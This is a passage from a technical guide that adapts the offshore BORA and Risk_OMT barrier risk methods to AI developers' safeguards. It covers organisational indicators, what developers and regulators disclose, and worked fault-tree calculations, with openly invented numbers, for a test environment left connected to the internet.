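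One measure that an AI team might easily overlook is the number of safety-system overrides that the crew extended into the next shift. An engineer might switch off a classifier for one customer while investigating false alarms, and then go home. If nobody switches it back on, that customer has one barrier fewer than the barrier diagram shows.

In their case study, Lee and colleagues simulated the vessel's indicators over a 25-year life, using wave-shaped curves with a randomly changing average for the operational and organisational ones. The study therefore doesn't overcome the shortage of data that limits BORA and similar methods, and it provides no evidence that vessels with more overdue inspections have more leaks. Their list of indicators is still a good source of ideas.

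The method they examined, the risk barometer, converts each indicator into a score on a common scale, such as 1 to 6. The simplest conversion is a straight line, but it can give the wrong BORA letter. Suppose a company sets 0 overdue fixes as the best state (1, or A) and 50 as the worst (6, or F). On a straight line, 10 overdue fixes score 2, or B. But if the baseline period also had 10, the score should be C by definition.

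The analyst can correct this by setting three points and joining them with two lines. The first line runs from 0 overdue fixes (score 1) to 10 (score 3), and the second from 10 to 50 (score 6). With 30 overdue fixes, the score is then 4.5, halfway between D and E, whereas the single line would have given 4.

The table below lists suggested indicators for the main factors. They draw on offshore practice and the review data discussed earlier, but nobody appears to have tested the set on an AI deployment.

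| Factor | Indicator | Where to find it | Who can see it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Number and age of unanswered alerts | Alert queue | Monitoring team | Falls if someone raises the alert threshold or closes old alerts in bulk |
| Workload | Median time per review | Review software | Monitoring team, team leads | Easy cases are quick; an open window is not the same as reading |
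| Workload (staffing) | Reviewers on each shift | Rota, login records | Team leads, any outside contractor | People on the rota may be ill or busy elsewhere |
| Fatigue | Overtime and nights on call | Timesheets, paging software | Managers, personnel department | Salaried engineers may not record overtime |
| Time pressure | Days between the final model and its release | Model registry, release calendar | Release managers | Testers may have started on an earlier version; a late change may restart the clock |
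| Work practice | Required checks with no record of completion | Checklists, deployment logs | Engineering managers | A signature does not prove that anyone looked |
| Supervision | Share of missing signatures that a team lead queried within a week | Ticketing system | Team leads and their managers | Some leads deal with problems in person and leave no record |
| Competence | Share of reviewers with up-to-date training in the current system | Training records | Personnel department, team leads | Attendance does not show understanding |
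| Maintenance quality | Days since each safeguard's last full test | Test records | Owner of the safeguard | A recent test may use old attacks |
| Maintenance quality | Number and age of overdue fixes | Issue tracker | Engineers, product managers | Someone can move the deadline or lower the priority |
| Change management | Configuration changes that no second person reviewed | Version control, access logs | Infrastructure engineers | Changes made by hand may leave no trace there |
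| Communication, and pressure that leaves no log | Anonymous staff survey | Survey provider | Senior managers, usually as a summary | Staff who fear recognition may stay silent or give safe answers |

Several indicators make sense only in pairs. Suppose three reviewers spend five minutes on each alert, so they handle 36 an hour while 40 new ones arrive. The backlog grows by four alerts every hour. If a manager then asks for faster work and the average review drops to four minutes, the team handles 45 an hour and the backlog starts to shrink. An analyst who looked only at the backlog would think the workload problem was over, although each alert now gets a fifth less review time. Similarly, the number of reviewers per shift is of little use unless the analyst knows how many alerts they faced.

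The number of days between the final model and its release is also more useful when divided by the number of days the full set of safety tests needs. Ten days is comfortable if the tests take three, and very tight if they take nine. The analyst should get the testing time from the testers.

If the developer uses the logged rate of skipped checks, say 2%, as the average probability of the basic event, it can't also use that rate to score work practice. A later rise to 6% is also a direct measurement of the event, so the developer should use it to update the probability. To score work practice independently, the analyst could look at habits in other tasks, such as how often engineers approve a colleague's change within a minute of opening it.

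Surveys can reveal conditions that logs don't record, such as a manager hinting that a check can wait. Questions about recent events get more definite answers than questions about opinions, so "In the past month, did you shorten or skip a required check because you had no time?" is better than "Do you feel that safety has priority?" The analyst should check the spread of the answers before averaging them. If the day shift would earn an A for workload and the night shift an E, the average is a C, which describes neither shift.

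Anonymity is difficult to protect in small teams. In a team of five reviewers, a manager could probably guess who wrote a critical answer, so an outside provider should collect the responses and combine the results from small teams. The report should also give the response rate. If only 30% of the staff answered, the analyst knows very little about the others, and those with the most to complain about may be among them.

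The analyst needs evidence only on the factors in the table that have a weight for the event being analysed. For "the second engineer skips the check", these are work practice, workload, supervision, communication and time pressure. Before relying on an indicator, it is worth examining about thirty of the underlying records by hand. An analyst who spends an hour on thirty signed checklists might find that engineers signed most of them after the evaluation had started. All the indicators should also cover the same weeks, or the scores will combine conditions that never occurred together.

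(These indicators lose some of their value once managers have targets for them, because staff can improve the figure without improving the condition.)

### What developers make public

An outside analyst can see hardly any of this. A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, usually includes test results and describes the safeguards. In a risk report, the developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both can help an analyst estimate average probabilities if they include failure rates from testing, but their coverage varies. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that developers had adopted model cards and system cards unevenly, and that most organisations did not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

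Dates are the most useful details in such a document for scoring organisational factors. An outsider can fill in the time-pressure row of the table if the document gives the day the developer settled on the final version, the period when testers had access to it, and the release date. If testers worked only on an earlier version, that is also worth recording, because their results may not apply to the released model.

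Press reports sometimes claim that a company shortened its testing. The analyst should note the date, the model concerned, and whether the journalist's source had seen the schedule or only heard about it. Even a reliable report is evidence about one release and can't support a score for the company's normal practice, because journalists have little reason to write about a release whose testing went to plan.

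Most companies' published safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will assess and reduce severe risks, are easier to compare. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them. It found that all twelve include some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or a third party, and nine cover when or how often the company will run its evaluations.

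The safety organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies more strictly, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For risk governance, the part closest to BORA's organisational factors, the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a senior executive responsible for risk.

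These results are compatible with METR's, because METR recorded only whether a policy contains an element, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how specific the commitment is. They found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to determine whether a company has kept its word. A company that combined the best governance commitments from the twelve frameworks would have scored 75% for governance, so the low scores don't mean that good governance is impossible.

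Analysts should not turn any of these percentages into a letter grade from A to F. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match actual practice, and that their scoring involves judgement. For example, a company may have excellent internal auditors without publishing an audit commitment, or may ignore its detailed policy when it is busy. Frameworks also change, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened commitments without a clear justification, so analysts should cite the version and date.

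A published framework is still useful for writing anchors. If a company promises to test a safeguard every three months, an outsider can define "overdue" as more than three months since the last test, even though only the company knows when that test took place. Where there is not enough public evidence to score a factor, the accurate entry is "unknown", because a C would record conditions as average without evidence that they are.

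### What regulators and auditors can obtain

Public authorities have more access, and that access was about to increase at the end of 2026. The table shows the position in late November 2026. It is based on official guidance and legal or trade summaries, so anyone with a duty to comply should consult the laws themselves.

| Rules | Status | What authorities or auditors receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enforcement powers due from 2 August 2026 | The company's safety framework; further information and access to models on request |
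| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration details |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar material, plus independent compliance audits |

**The European Union** has the broadest powers on this list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that from August 2026 the Commission could request information, obtain access to models and recall them. The overview dates from July 2025, so it describes the timetable and not any use of these powers. Developers can follow the Code or show compliance in another way. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with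 the most advanced models.

Some of the Code's expectations closely match BORA's factors. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code includes commitments to assign clear responsibility for managing risk and to give the people in charge enough resources. Providers should also foster a healthy risk culture, for instance by regularly telling employees about whistleblower protection and allowing internal challenges to decisions. METR's (2025) framework template, which is based on the Code, has headings for resources, risk culture, readiness for serious incidents, and record keeping.

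A regulator could reasonably ask for the evidence behind each of those headings, and the reviewers' rota would be a good place to start. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to information that companies send to the European AI Office, so very little of this evidence would reach the public.

California requires large developers to publish a framework and, in the legal text METR quotes, to "write, implement, comply with" it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which compares the state laws, adds that developers must have whistleblower protections. For scoring, those protections may be more useful than the published documents, because an employee can report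 that a team signs its checklists without doing the checks.

New York finalized its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the law gives rulemaking authority to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT had opened its registration portal by late November, and large developers have to register by 1 January 2027. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and at least one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

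From then on, large developers have to send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance makes these due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, although a company can agree on another reasonable schedule with the office. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or damage above $1 billion. Because that threshold is high, the summaries may not include how many second checks the engineers skipped.

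New York's incident rules might also produce better data. The 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. National Law Review therefore advises companies to record when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed them, and when somebody decided whether to report. These records would also show how long people take to respond to a serious alarm, which an analyst would otherwise have to estimate. According to Infobae, anyone can report a suspected critical incident to DIGIT, so the office may learn of cases that a company missed or chose not to classify as incidents.

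The state can also seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This may give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because the number of reviewers is evidence of compliance if a framework promises two on every shift, but hardly any rota could prove a violation if it promises only "appropriate staffing". According to The Paypers, a new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks. The centre could ask for more precise wording.

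None of the duties in these summaries specifically mentions alert backlogs, reviewers per shift or skipped checks. The authorities automatically receive mostly policies, risk summaries and incident reports. Incident reports on their own are a poor basis for scoring, because they cover only the times when something went wrong. For example, if 80% of a company's incidents happened in weeks with heavy overtime, the regulator still needs to know how common such weeks are. If 80% of all weeks had heavy overtime, the incident figure would be no evidence that overtime makes incidents more likely.

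Illinois may come closest to filling this gap, since its law adds independent safety compliance audits from the start of 2027. Their value for barrier analysis will depend on which records the auditors can inspect. Auditors who can export data from the alert queue, the rota and the change log could score most of the factors in the indicator table, whereas reading only the policies will tell them what the company intended. Auditors with that access should choose the weeks to examine, include at least one just before a release, and ask for the original timestamps rather than the company's summary.

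## Calculating the adjusted risk: a worked example

Once the analyst has average probabilities, weights and scores, the calculation takes three steps. The analyst converts each letter score to a number, combines the numbers with the weights to adjust the probability of each basic event, and puts the adjusted probabilities back into the fault trees and the barrier diagram. A spreadsheet can handle the arithmetic. It is harder to decide how much the worst conditions can raise the probability of each event, and in the AI example below that choice alone changes the result about fifteenfold.

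### From letters to an adjustment factor

Haugen and colleagues use one formula for every basic event and for the initiating event:

adjusted probability = average probability × sum of (weight × Q)

The adjustment factor is the sum over all the influencing factors that act on the event. Q is the number assigned to a factor's score. A score of C, the average state, gives a Q of 1, so a factor with that score changes nothing.

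To find Q for the other letters, experts estimate the event's probability at a company where every factor is at its best (P_low) and at one where every factor is at its worst (P_high). Q at A is P_low divided by the event's average probability, and Q at F is P_high divided by the same average. Linear interpolation gives the remaining values, with B halfway from A to C, D one-third of the way from C to F, and E two-thirds of the way.

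| Score | Limits at half and twice the average | Limits at a fifth and five times | Limits at a tenth and ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1.33 | 2.33 | 4 |
| E | 1.67 | 3.67 | 7 |
| F | 2 | 5 | 10 |

With the widest limits, an F raises Q by 9 but an A lowers it by only 0.9, so an A for training can't cancel an F for time pressure when the two have the same weight.

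The limits describe how much the probability differs between the best and the worst companies. They don't describe uncertainty about the average, so an analyst shouldn't use a confidence interval from a test record as the limits. To check the spreadsheet, the analyst can set every score to A, then to C, then to F. The results should be P_low, the average and P_high, in that order.

### A valve left open offshore

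Sklet, Vinnem and Aven (2006) applied the formula to a Norwegian platform in *Barrier and operational risk analysis of hydrocarbon releases (BORA-Release) Part II*, and Haugen and colleagues reused the case in BORA's closing report. Crews inspected the pipes from the wells 28 times a year. After each inspection, a technician opened small valves to run a leak test and could forget to close one. The technician had no written procedure or list of valve positions, because the test was routine. Nobody else had to check the work, so the technician's own check was the only barrier.

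The average probabilities were 0.003 for leaving a valve open, 0.01 for skipping the check, and 0.33 for doing the check and missing the valve. The check therefore fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.33 = 0.3367, and the leak frequency is

28 × 0.003 × 0.3367 = 0.0283 a year, or one leak in about 35 years.

That answer depends heavily on the 0.003. BORA's own list of recommended values gives 0.05 for leaving a valve in the wrong position, which would mean a leak about every two years.

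On this platform, time pressure, work practice and the human-machine interface (for example, how clearly the valves were labelled) scored D, and everything else scored C. For the error itself, time pressure had a weight of 10/28 and the interface 2/28, so the factors scored D had a combined weight of 0.43. Sklet and colleagues set the limits for this event at 0.001 and 0.009, a third of the average and three times the average, which gives D a value of 1.67. The adjustment factor is therefore 0.43 × 1.67 + 0.57 × 1 = 1.29.

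Sklet and colleagues repeat these steps for the other two events and get 0.041 leaks a year, 46% above the average. The BORA report gives 0.0842 for the same case, using the same averages, weights and scores. It doesn't list the limits it used, but limits of a tenth and ten times the average reproduce its figure exactly if probabilities are capped at 1.

| Event | Average | Limits in the 2006 article | Adjusted | Limits that reproduce the BORA report | Adjusted |
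|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician leaves a valve open | 0.003 | 0.001–0.009 | 0.0039 | 0.0003–0.03 | 0.0069 |
| Technician skips the check | 0.01 | 0.003–0.03 | 0.015 | 0.001–0.1 | 0.033 |
| Technician checks but misses the valve | 0.33 | 0.066–0.66 | 0.37 | 0.033–1 | 0.42 |
| **Leaks a year** | **0.028** | | **0.041** | | **0.084** |

So two analyses of the same platform, with three authors in common, differ by a factor of two only because their limits differ. Reviewers of such an analysis should ask for the limits before looking at the result.

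Both texts also calculate the effect of adding a second person's check, which is skipped with probability 0.01 and, if done, misses the valve with probability 0.1. The check therefore fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, which gives 0.0283 × 0.109 = 0.0031 leaks a year. The BORA report prints 0.0056, which does not follow from the inputs it lists. The difference comes from an assumption in the 2006 article by Sklet and colleagues that there is a 10% chance the work plan omits the second check. The check then fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.109 = 0.198, which gives 0.0056 leaks a year.

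The second check cuts the probability of a leak by a factor of five at average scores (0.0283 to 0.0056), but only by about three in the report's adjusted figures for poor conditions (0.0842 to 0.0270), because the haste that makes the technician miss the valve also affects the checker. An analyst who estimates the benefit of a new barrier from average probabilities will therefore overstate it for a company with poor conditions, where the barrier is most needed.

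Having several barriers also makes the total more sensitive to working conditions. Sklet and colleagues analysed wrongly fitted flanges on the same platform, where three barriers could stop the error from causing a leak. The average frequency was much lower, at 0.0012 leaks a year, but adjusting for the platform's conditions more than tripled it. Those conditions raised the frequency of the error by 27% and the barriers' failure probabilities by 10%, 36% and 66%, and these increases multiply.

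### The test environment under average conditions

The same steps work for the test environment that an engineer leaves connected to the internet. All numbers from here on are invented. "Average" means the developer's own conditions when it collected its failure data. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses six basic events instead of the many in the full fault trees.

The developer sets up 200 environments a year, and the engineer leaves the connection open in 1% of them. The 1% figure is the low end of BORA's range for a valve left in the wrong position. With BORA's middle value of 5%, every frequency below would be five times as high.

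| Barrier | Chance that nobody does it | Chance that it misses the connection | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's self-check | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.314 |
| Second engineer's check | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 |
| Automated network test | Included in the next column | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The 0.05 miss rate for the network test is far higher than 1,000 trials without a miss would suggest, because it also covers times when nobody ran the test and routes that the trials didn't include.

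We expect the evaluation to start with an open connection 200 × 0.01 × 0.314 × 0.145 × 0.05 = 0.0046 times a year, or about once in 220 years. Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently, which is optimistic.

### The same environment in a bad year

Now suppose the developer is releasing models faster than before. The analyst scores eight factors:

| Factor | Score | What the analyst found |
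|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | E | Half of the evaluations left less than four working hours for the second check |
| Staffing | E | Two engineers do the second checks that four used to share |
| Supervision | D | The team lead follows up fewer of the missing signatures |
| Work practice | D | Engineers approve more of each other's routine changes within a minute |
| Procedures | D | The checklist is out of date in two places |
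| Maintenance | D | The last full test of the network tool was five months ago |
| Competence | C | The engineers are as well trained as before |
| Change management | C | As many configuration changes get a second review as before |

Staffing here means the number of people available for the work, and time pressure means the hours left before a fixed date. They are separate factors because a release date can move without anyone joining the team. For simplicity, this example uses the same time pressure score for every event. In the valve example, Haugen and colleagues scored each factor separately for each event, since two people on the same job may not be equally rushed.

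The panel's lower and upper limits are half and twice the average for the two human misses, and a fifth and five times the average for everything else.

| Basic event | Average | Factors with rating and score | Adjustment factor | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer leaves the connection open | 0.01 | Time pressure 10 (E), competence 8 (C), procedures 6 (D) | 2.44 | 0.024 |
| Engineer skips the self-check | 0.02 | Work practice 10 (D), time pressure 8 (E), supervision 6 (D) | 2.78 | 0.056 |
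| Engineer does the self-check but misses the connection | 0.3 | Time pressure 10 (E), competence 10 (C) | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Second engineer skips the check | 0.05 | Staffing 10 (E), time pressure 8 (E), supervision 6 (D) | 3.33 | 0.167 |
| Second engineer does the check but misses the connection | 0.1 | Time pressure 10 (E), competence 10 (C) | 1.33 | 0.133 |
| Network test misses the connection | 0.05 | Maintenance 10 (D), change management 10 (C) | 1.67 | 0.083 |

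In the first row, the ratings add up to 24, so the adjustment factor is (10 × 3.67 + 8 × 1 + 6 × 2.33) / 24 = 2.44. The rest of the calculation repeats the average case with the new probabilities:

- Engineers leave the connection open 200 × 0.0244 = 4.9 times a year, up from 2.
- The self-check fails with probability 0.056 + 0.944 × 0.40 = 0.433, up from 0.314.
- The second check fails with probability 0.167 + 0.833 × 0.133 = 0.278, up from 0.145.
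- The network test fails with probability 0.083, up from 0.05.

The product is 0.049 a year, about eleven times the average. No basic event became more than 3.3 times as likely, but the error became more likely and all three barriers weakened at the same time. It is more useful to read 0.049 as roughly a one-in-twenty chance within the year than as one event in twenty years, because conditions at an AI developer are very unlikely to stay the same for two decades.

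The analyst has to adjust the basic events before recombining them. The six adjustment factors average 2.1, and applying that average once to the final frequency would give 0.0098 a year, a fifth of the correct figure.

Under average conditions, the second check fails mostly because the second engineer does it but overlooks the connection. In the intermediate figures for the bad year, skipped checks account for 0.167 of the 0.278 probability that the second check fails. Better training for the second engineer would therefore address the smaller part of the problem.

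The example assumes that the time pressure lasts all year. If it were confined to the 40 set-ups in the weeks before a release, and time pressure scored B for the other 160, the analyst would calculate the two groups separately. With the other scores unchanged, the 40 rushed set-ups would contribute 0.0098 a year and the other 160 would contribute 0.0087, so a fifth of the set-ups would produce over half of the total risk of 0.018.

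### Comparing measures

Managers usually want to know what to fix, so the analyst compares measures by changing one score or average at a time and repeating the calculation.

| Measure | Times a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | – |
| Restore time pressure from E to C | 0.015 | 69% |
| Halve the network test's average miss rate | 0.025 | 50% |
| Restore maintenance from D to C | 0.029 | 40% |
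| Restore staffing from E to C | 0.041 | 17% |
| Restore procedures from D to C | 0.042 | 14% |
| Restore supervision from D to C | 0.046 | 6% |
| Restore work practice from D to C | 0.048 | 2% |

Time pressure comes first because it acts on five of the six events. Restoring it to C means that at most 15% of evaluations leave less than four working hours for the second check. Halving the network test's miss rate halves the total frequency whatever the other scores are, because every path to the outcome goes through that test. If the developer did both, the frequency would fall to about 0.008, since the remaining shares are multiplied rather than the reductions added.

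Sklet and colleagues found a similar pattern offshore. For the valve and flange scenarios together, improving time pressure from D to C cut the leak frequency by 28%. The same improvement in communication, which affected only one basic event, cut it by 2%. Raising every factor by one grade cut it by 61%, and adding the second check to the valve work cut it by 68%.

The lowest rankings on such a list are worth questioning, because a measure can look useless when nobody has linked the factor to the event. Work practice is last because the invented panel linked it only to the skipped self-check. If the panel had also rated it 10 for the second engineer's skipped check, as BORA's experts did for a skipped third-party check, restoring it would reduce the frequency by 8% instead of 2%.

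Haugen and colleagues add that, for the whole table, the factors must be at least as detailed as the choices the manager faces. A single staffing score for the year can't show whether an extra engineer is more useful on weekdays or at weekends. To find out, the analyst would need separate scores and counts of set-ups for each.

### How much depends on the scale

BORA gives two sets of values for grades D and E. With limits of a tenth and ten times the average, the straight-line rule puts D at 4 and E at 7. BORA's second case study, which converted grades from staff workshops and audit reports, used 2.5 for D and 5.5 for E with the same end points. The second scale rises slowly at first and then faster, so a D is only half as far above the average.

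The table below applies four scales to the bad year. The second row spaces D and E in the same proportions as the workshop scale. In the last row, the two human misses keep their narrower limits, for a reason explained later.

| Scale | Q at D and E for most events | Times a year | With time pressure at C | With the network test's miss rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to twice the average for all events | 1.33 and 1.67 | 0.013 | 0.0065 | 0.0067 |
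| Limits as in the example, workshop spacing | 1.67 and 3 | 0.026 | 0.0095 | 0.013 |
| Limits as in the example, straight lines | 2.33 and 3.67 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| A tenth to ten times the average for most events | 4 and 7 | 0.20 | 0.044 | 0.099 |

Depending on the limits chosen, the same scores and weights can give one open connection in 75 years or one in five. If the developer has decided to accept no more than 0.05 a year, the choice of limits determines whether it passes, and someone who knows that threshold could choose limits that produce a pass. The panel should therefore fix the limits before anyone scores the company.

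The comparison between the two measures is much more stable. Relieving time pressure is the better measure on all four scales, but on the narrowest the two are practically equal, and the manager might reasonably choose the cheaper one. Similarly, Haugen and colleagues consider BORA's numbers less important than the message that comes from using numbers consistently.

Records can narrow the choice of limits. If engineers normally skip 2% of self-checks but skip 8% in the week before a release, P_high has to be at least 0.08, so Q at F can't be below 4. This rules out the narrowest scale in the table for that event. The company's own logs can't provide an upper bound, because the worst developer in the industry may be far worse than this one has ever been.

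### Two ways the formula goes wrong

A weighted average can understate the risk when one factor is very bad. Suppose the company moves half of its test environments to a new network and nobody tells the team that maintains the network test. Change management scores F, but maintenance scores A because the team has tested the tool thoroughly on the old routes. The adjustment factor is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.6, which gives a miss rate of 0.13. But the tool never tries the new route, so it misses every open connection in half of the environments. Its real miss rate is at least 0.5, and it is 0.54 if the old rate of 0.083 applies to the other half. The frequency in the bad year would then be 0.32, or roughly one open connection every three years, compared with 0.077 using the weighted average.

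The remedy is to add a separate basic event to the fault tree, as in the case of an engineer who has too little time to respond. This event is "the test does not try every route out", and its probability is the share of environments on the new network.

Milder dilution is harder to notice. In BORA's second case study, staff gave some factors a D, yet no adjustment factor was above 1. On the workshop scale, a D with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.3 to the adjustment factor, and scores of A on factors with a combined weight of one-third cancel that increase. On the straight-line scale, the same D would add 0.6, and some of those events might have been rated worse than average. An analyst should list every D, E and F next to the final result so that a good total doesn't hide them.

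**Large multipliers can push a probability above 1.** The engineer's self-check misses the connection 30% of the time. If the limits are a tenth and ten times the average, time pressure at E and competence at C give an adjustment factor of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4, which raises the miss rate to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The example therefore uses narrower limits for the human misses. Even limits of a fifth and five times the average would give a miss rate of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 if both factors scored F.

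It helps to ask the experts for the limits as probabilities, as the 2006 article states them, instead of as multipliers, because nobody will propose a probability above 1. If the multipliers already exist, the analyst can cap P_high at 1 and recalculate the steps below it. For the self-check, Q at F then falls from 10 to 3.33 and Q at E from 7 to 2.56, and the adjusted miss rate is 0.53. Letting the spreadsheet cut the adjusted miss rate from 1.2 to 1 is worse, because the self-check would then appear to miss every error and the analyst would lose the only sign that the limits were too wide.

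## Allowing for shared causes and uncertain scores

The figure of 0.049 open connections a year came from multiplying the failure probabilities of three barriers. This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently once the analyst has scored the conditions, and that every letter score is exactly right. Dropping the independence assumption nearly doubles the estimate in the running example. Allowing for uncertain scores changes it much less and takes far more work.

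### One condition behind several failures

Suppose two checks on the same job each fail 2% of the time in ordinary weeks and 20% of the time in rushed weeks, and one week in ten is rushed. Both checks fail together in 0.04% of cases in ordinary weeks and 4% in rushed weeks, which averages 0.44% over the year. Each check alone fails 3.8% of the time over the year, so an analyst who multiplies the two averages gets 0.14%, about a third of the correct figure. With a third check of the same kind, the correct figure is about 15 times the product of the averages. The error grows with the number of checks, so it is largest in the deployments that rely most heavily on layers.

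Correcting this requires only the separate calculation already used for the weeks before a release. The numbers then account for the shared influencing factor, just as the 0.049 includes every effect of time pressure in the bad year.

What the scores leave out is direct dependence. Suppose the second engineer sees that a respected colleague has ticked "connection closed" and only glances at the settings. The second check is now more likely to fail because the first one failed, and this would be true in the calmest week of the year. To tell the two apart, the analyst can hold the working conditions fixed and ask whether the second engineer would check differently without knowing the first engineer's result. If so, the checks depend on each other directly. (A shared checklist that omits the connection needs neither treatment, because it is one basic event that appears in both fault trees.)

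### The dependence factor in Risk_OMT

Vatn (2011), in *Risk_OMT*, a technical memo on the successor to BORA, uses a factor β for the chance that a second failure follows from the first. It starts at 0.05 and changes with four conditions:

β = 0.05 × 2^(closeness in time) × 3^(same crew) × 2^(stress) × 1.5^(complexity)

The numbers 2, 3, 2 and 1.5 are weights, and each exponent is a score from −1 (best) to 1 (worst). A score of 0 leaves β unchanged.

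| Condition | How Risk_OMT sets the score | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness in time | 1 for checking a plan after making it, 0.5 for two successive tasks, −1 for checking a job after doing it | 0.5 |
| Same crew | 1 for the same crew, −1 for a different one | 1 |
| Stress | From time pressure: −1 at A, 1 at F | 0.6 (time pressure is E) |
| Complexity | From the design and the human-machine interface: −1 if both are A, 1 if both are F | 0 |

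For the two engineers, β = 0.05 × 1.41 × 3 × 1.52 × 1, or about 0.32. Possible values range from 0.003 to 0.9. Moving the second check to a different crew reduces β more than any other single change, dividing it by nine.

The evidence for the weights is thin. Vatn took the four conditions from a 2009 review by Podofillini and colleagues, which found disagreement in the literature about which conditions create dependence and how strongly. Most of that literature concerns operators responding to an emergency, so Vatn assumed weaker dependence for routine work. For slips and lapses, where someone does the wrong thing without meaning to, the starting value is 0.03 instead of 0.05.

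To use β, the analyst replaces the second check's failure probability P with

β + (1 − β) × P

The second engineer repeats the first one's failure with probability β, and otherwise makes an independent check, which fails with probability P. In the bad year P was 0.278, so with β = 0.32 the second check fails with probability 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.278 = 0.51 whenever the self-check has failed. This raises the frequency from 0.049 to 0.090 a year. If the second engineer comes from another team, the crew score is −1, β falls to 0.04, and the frequency is 0.054 a year.

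The example doesn't apply β between the original error and the self-check, because the self-check's miss rate is meant for people checking their own work and so already includes their tendency to repeat a mistake.

Dependence also changes which measures are worth paying for:

| Measure | Times a year if the checks are independent | Times a year with β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Restore time pressure from E to C | 0.015 | 0.026 |
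| Halve the network test's average miss rate | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Restore staffing from E to C | 0.041 | 0.084 |
| Take the second engineer from another team | 0.049 | 0.054 |

The calculation that assumes independence shows no benefit from using another team, but with β this measure reduces the risk by 40%. Adding staff for the second check reduces the risk by 6% with β, instead of 17%, because the check still fails at least 32% of the time while the engineers trust each other's ticks. An outsider may know the network less well, but even if the outsider's competence scored F, the frequency would be only 0.061.

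### How far other treatments differ

The closeness score of 0.5 is debatable. Vatn's table gives −1 for a check that follows the job it checks, but has no entry for a check that follows another check. The example treats the two checks as successive tasks because the engineers do them on the same afternoon. A closeness score of −1 would give β = 0.11 and a frequency of 0.064. The complexity score of zero is also slightly worse than average, since it lies midway between C and D. Two scores of C would give β = 0.30.

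Vatn also combines the numbers differently. For an error with probability q₁ and a check on it that fails with probability q₂, the memo estimates the chance of both as

q₁ × q₂ + β × (the smaller of q₁ and q₂)

For the two checks, this gives 0.085 a year instead of 0.090. The two formulas agree well here, but Vatn's is an approximation for small probabilities. If both failures had a probability of 0.9 and β were also 0.9, it would give an impossible probability of 1.62. Human checks fail often enough that β + (1 − β) × P is the safer choice. The 2011 memo is the right source for Vatn's formula, because the version in the later course notes, Vatn (2024), in *PK8200*, has the wrong pair of probabilities in its second half.

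Those notes also give the dependence rules of SPAR-H, the nuclear method with fixed multipliers. The rules have the same form as the formula used here, with β fixed at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The level depends on whether the crew, the time and the location are the same, and sometimes on whether the second person has additional cues.

| Treatment of the second check | Chance that it fails after the self-check has failed | Open connections a year |
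|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.28 | 0.049 |
| Risk_OMT, another team | 0.30 | 0.054 |
| Risk_OMT, same team, closeness −1 | 0.36 | 0.064 |
| SPAR-H, another team, close in time (moderate) | 0.38 | 0.067 |
| Risk_OMT, same team, closeness 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.090 |
| SPAR-H, same team, close in time, different place (high) | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| SPAR-H, same team, close in time, same place (complete) | 1 | 0.18 |

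Under the strictest rule, a colleague who checks the same environment at the same desk on the same afternoon adds no protection. That seems too strict if both engineers open the settings, but about right if one signs because the other has signed. The methods' results differ by a factor of two or more for the same-team case, but an outside checker adds more protection under both. An analyst without data on dependence can rely on that conclusion more safely than on any single row.

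### Treating a score as evidence

BORA treats a score, such as an E for time pressure, as the factor's true state. Risk_OMT treats the true state as hidden and the score as an observation of it that may be wrong. It converts each letter to a number on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst): 0.08 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.42 for C, 0.58 for D, 0.75 for E and 0.92 for F.

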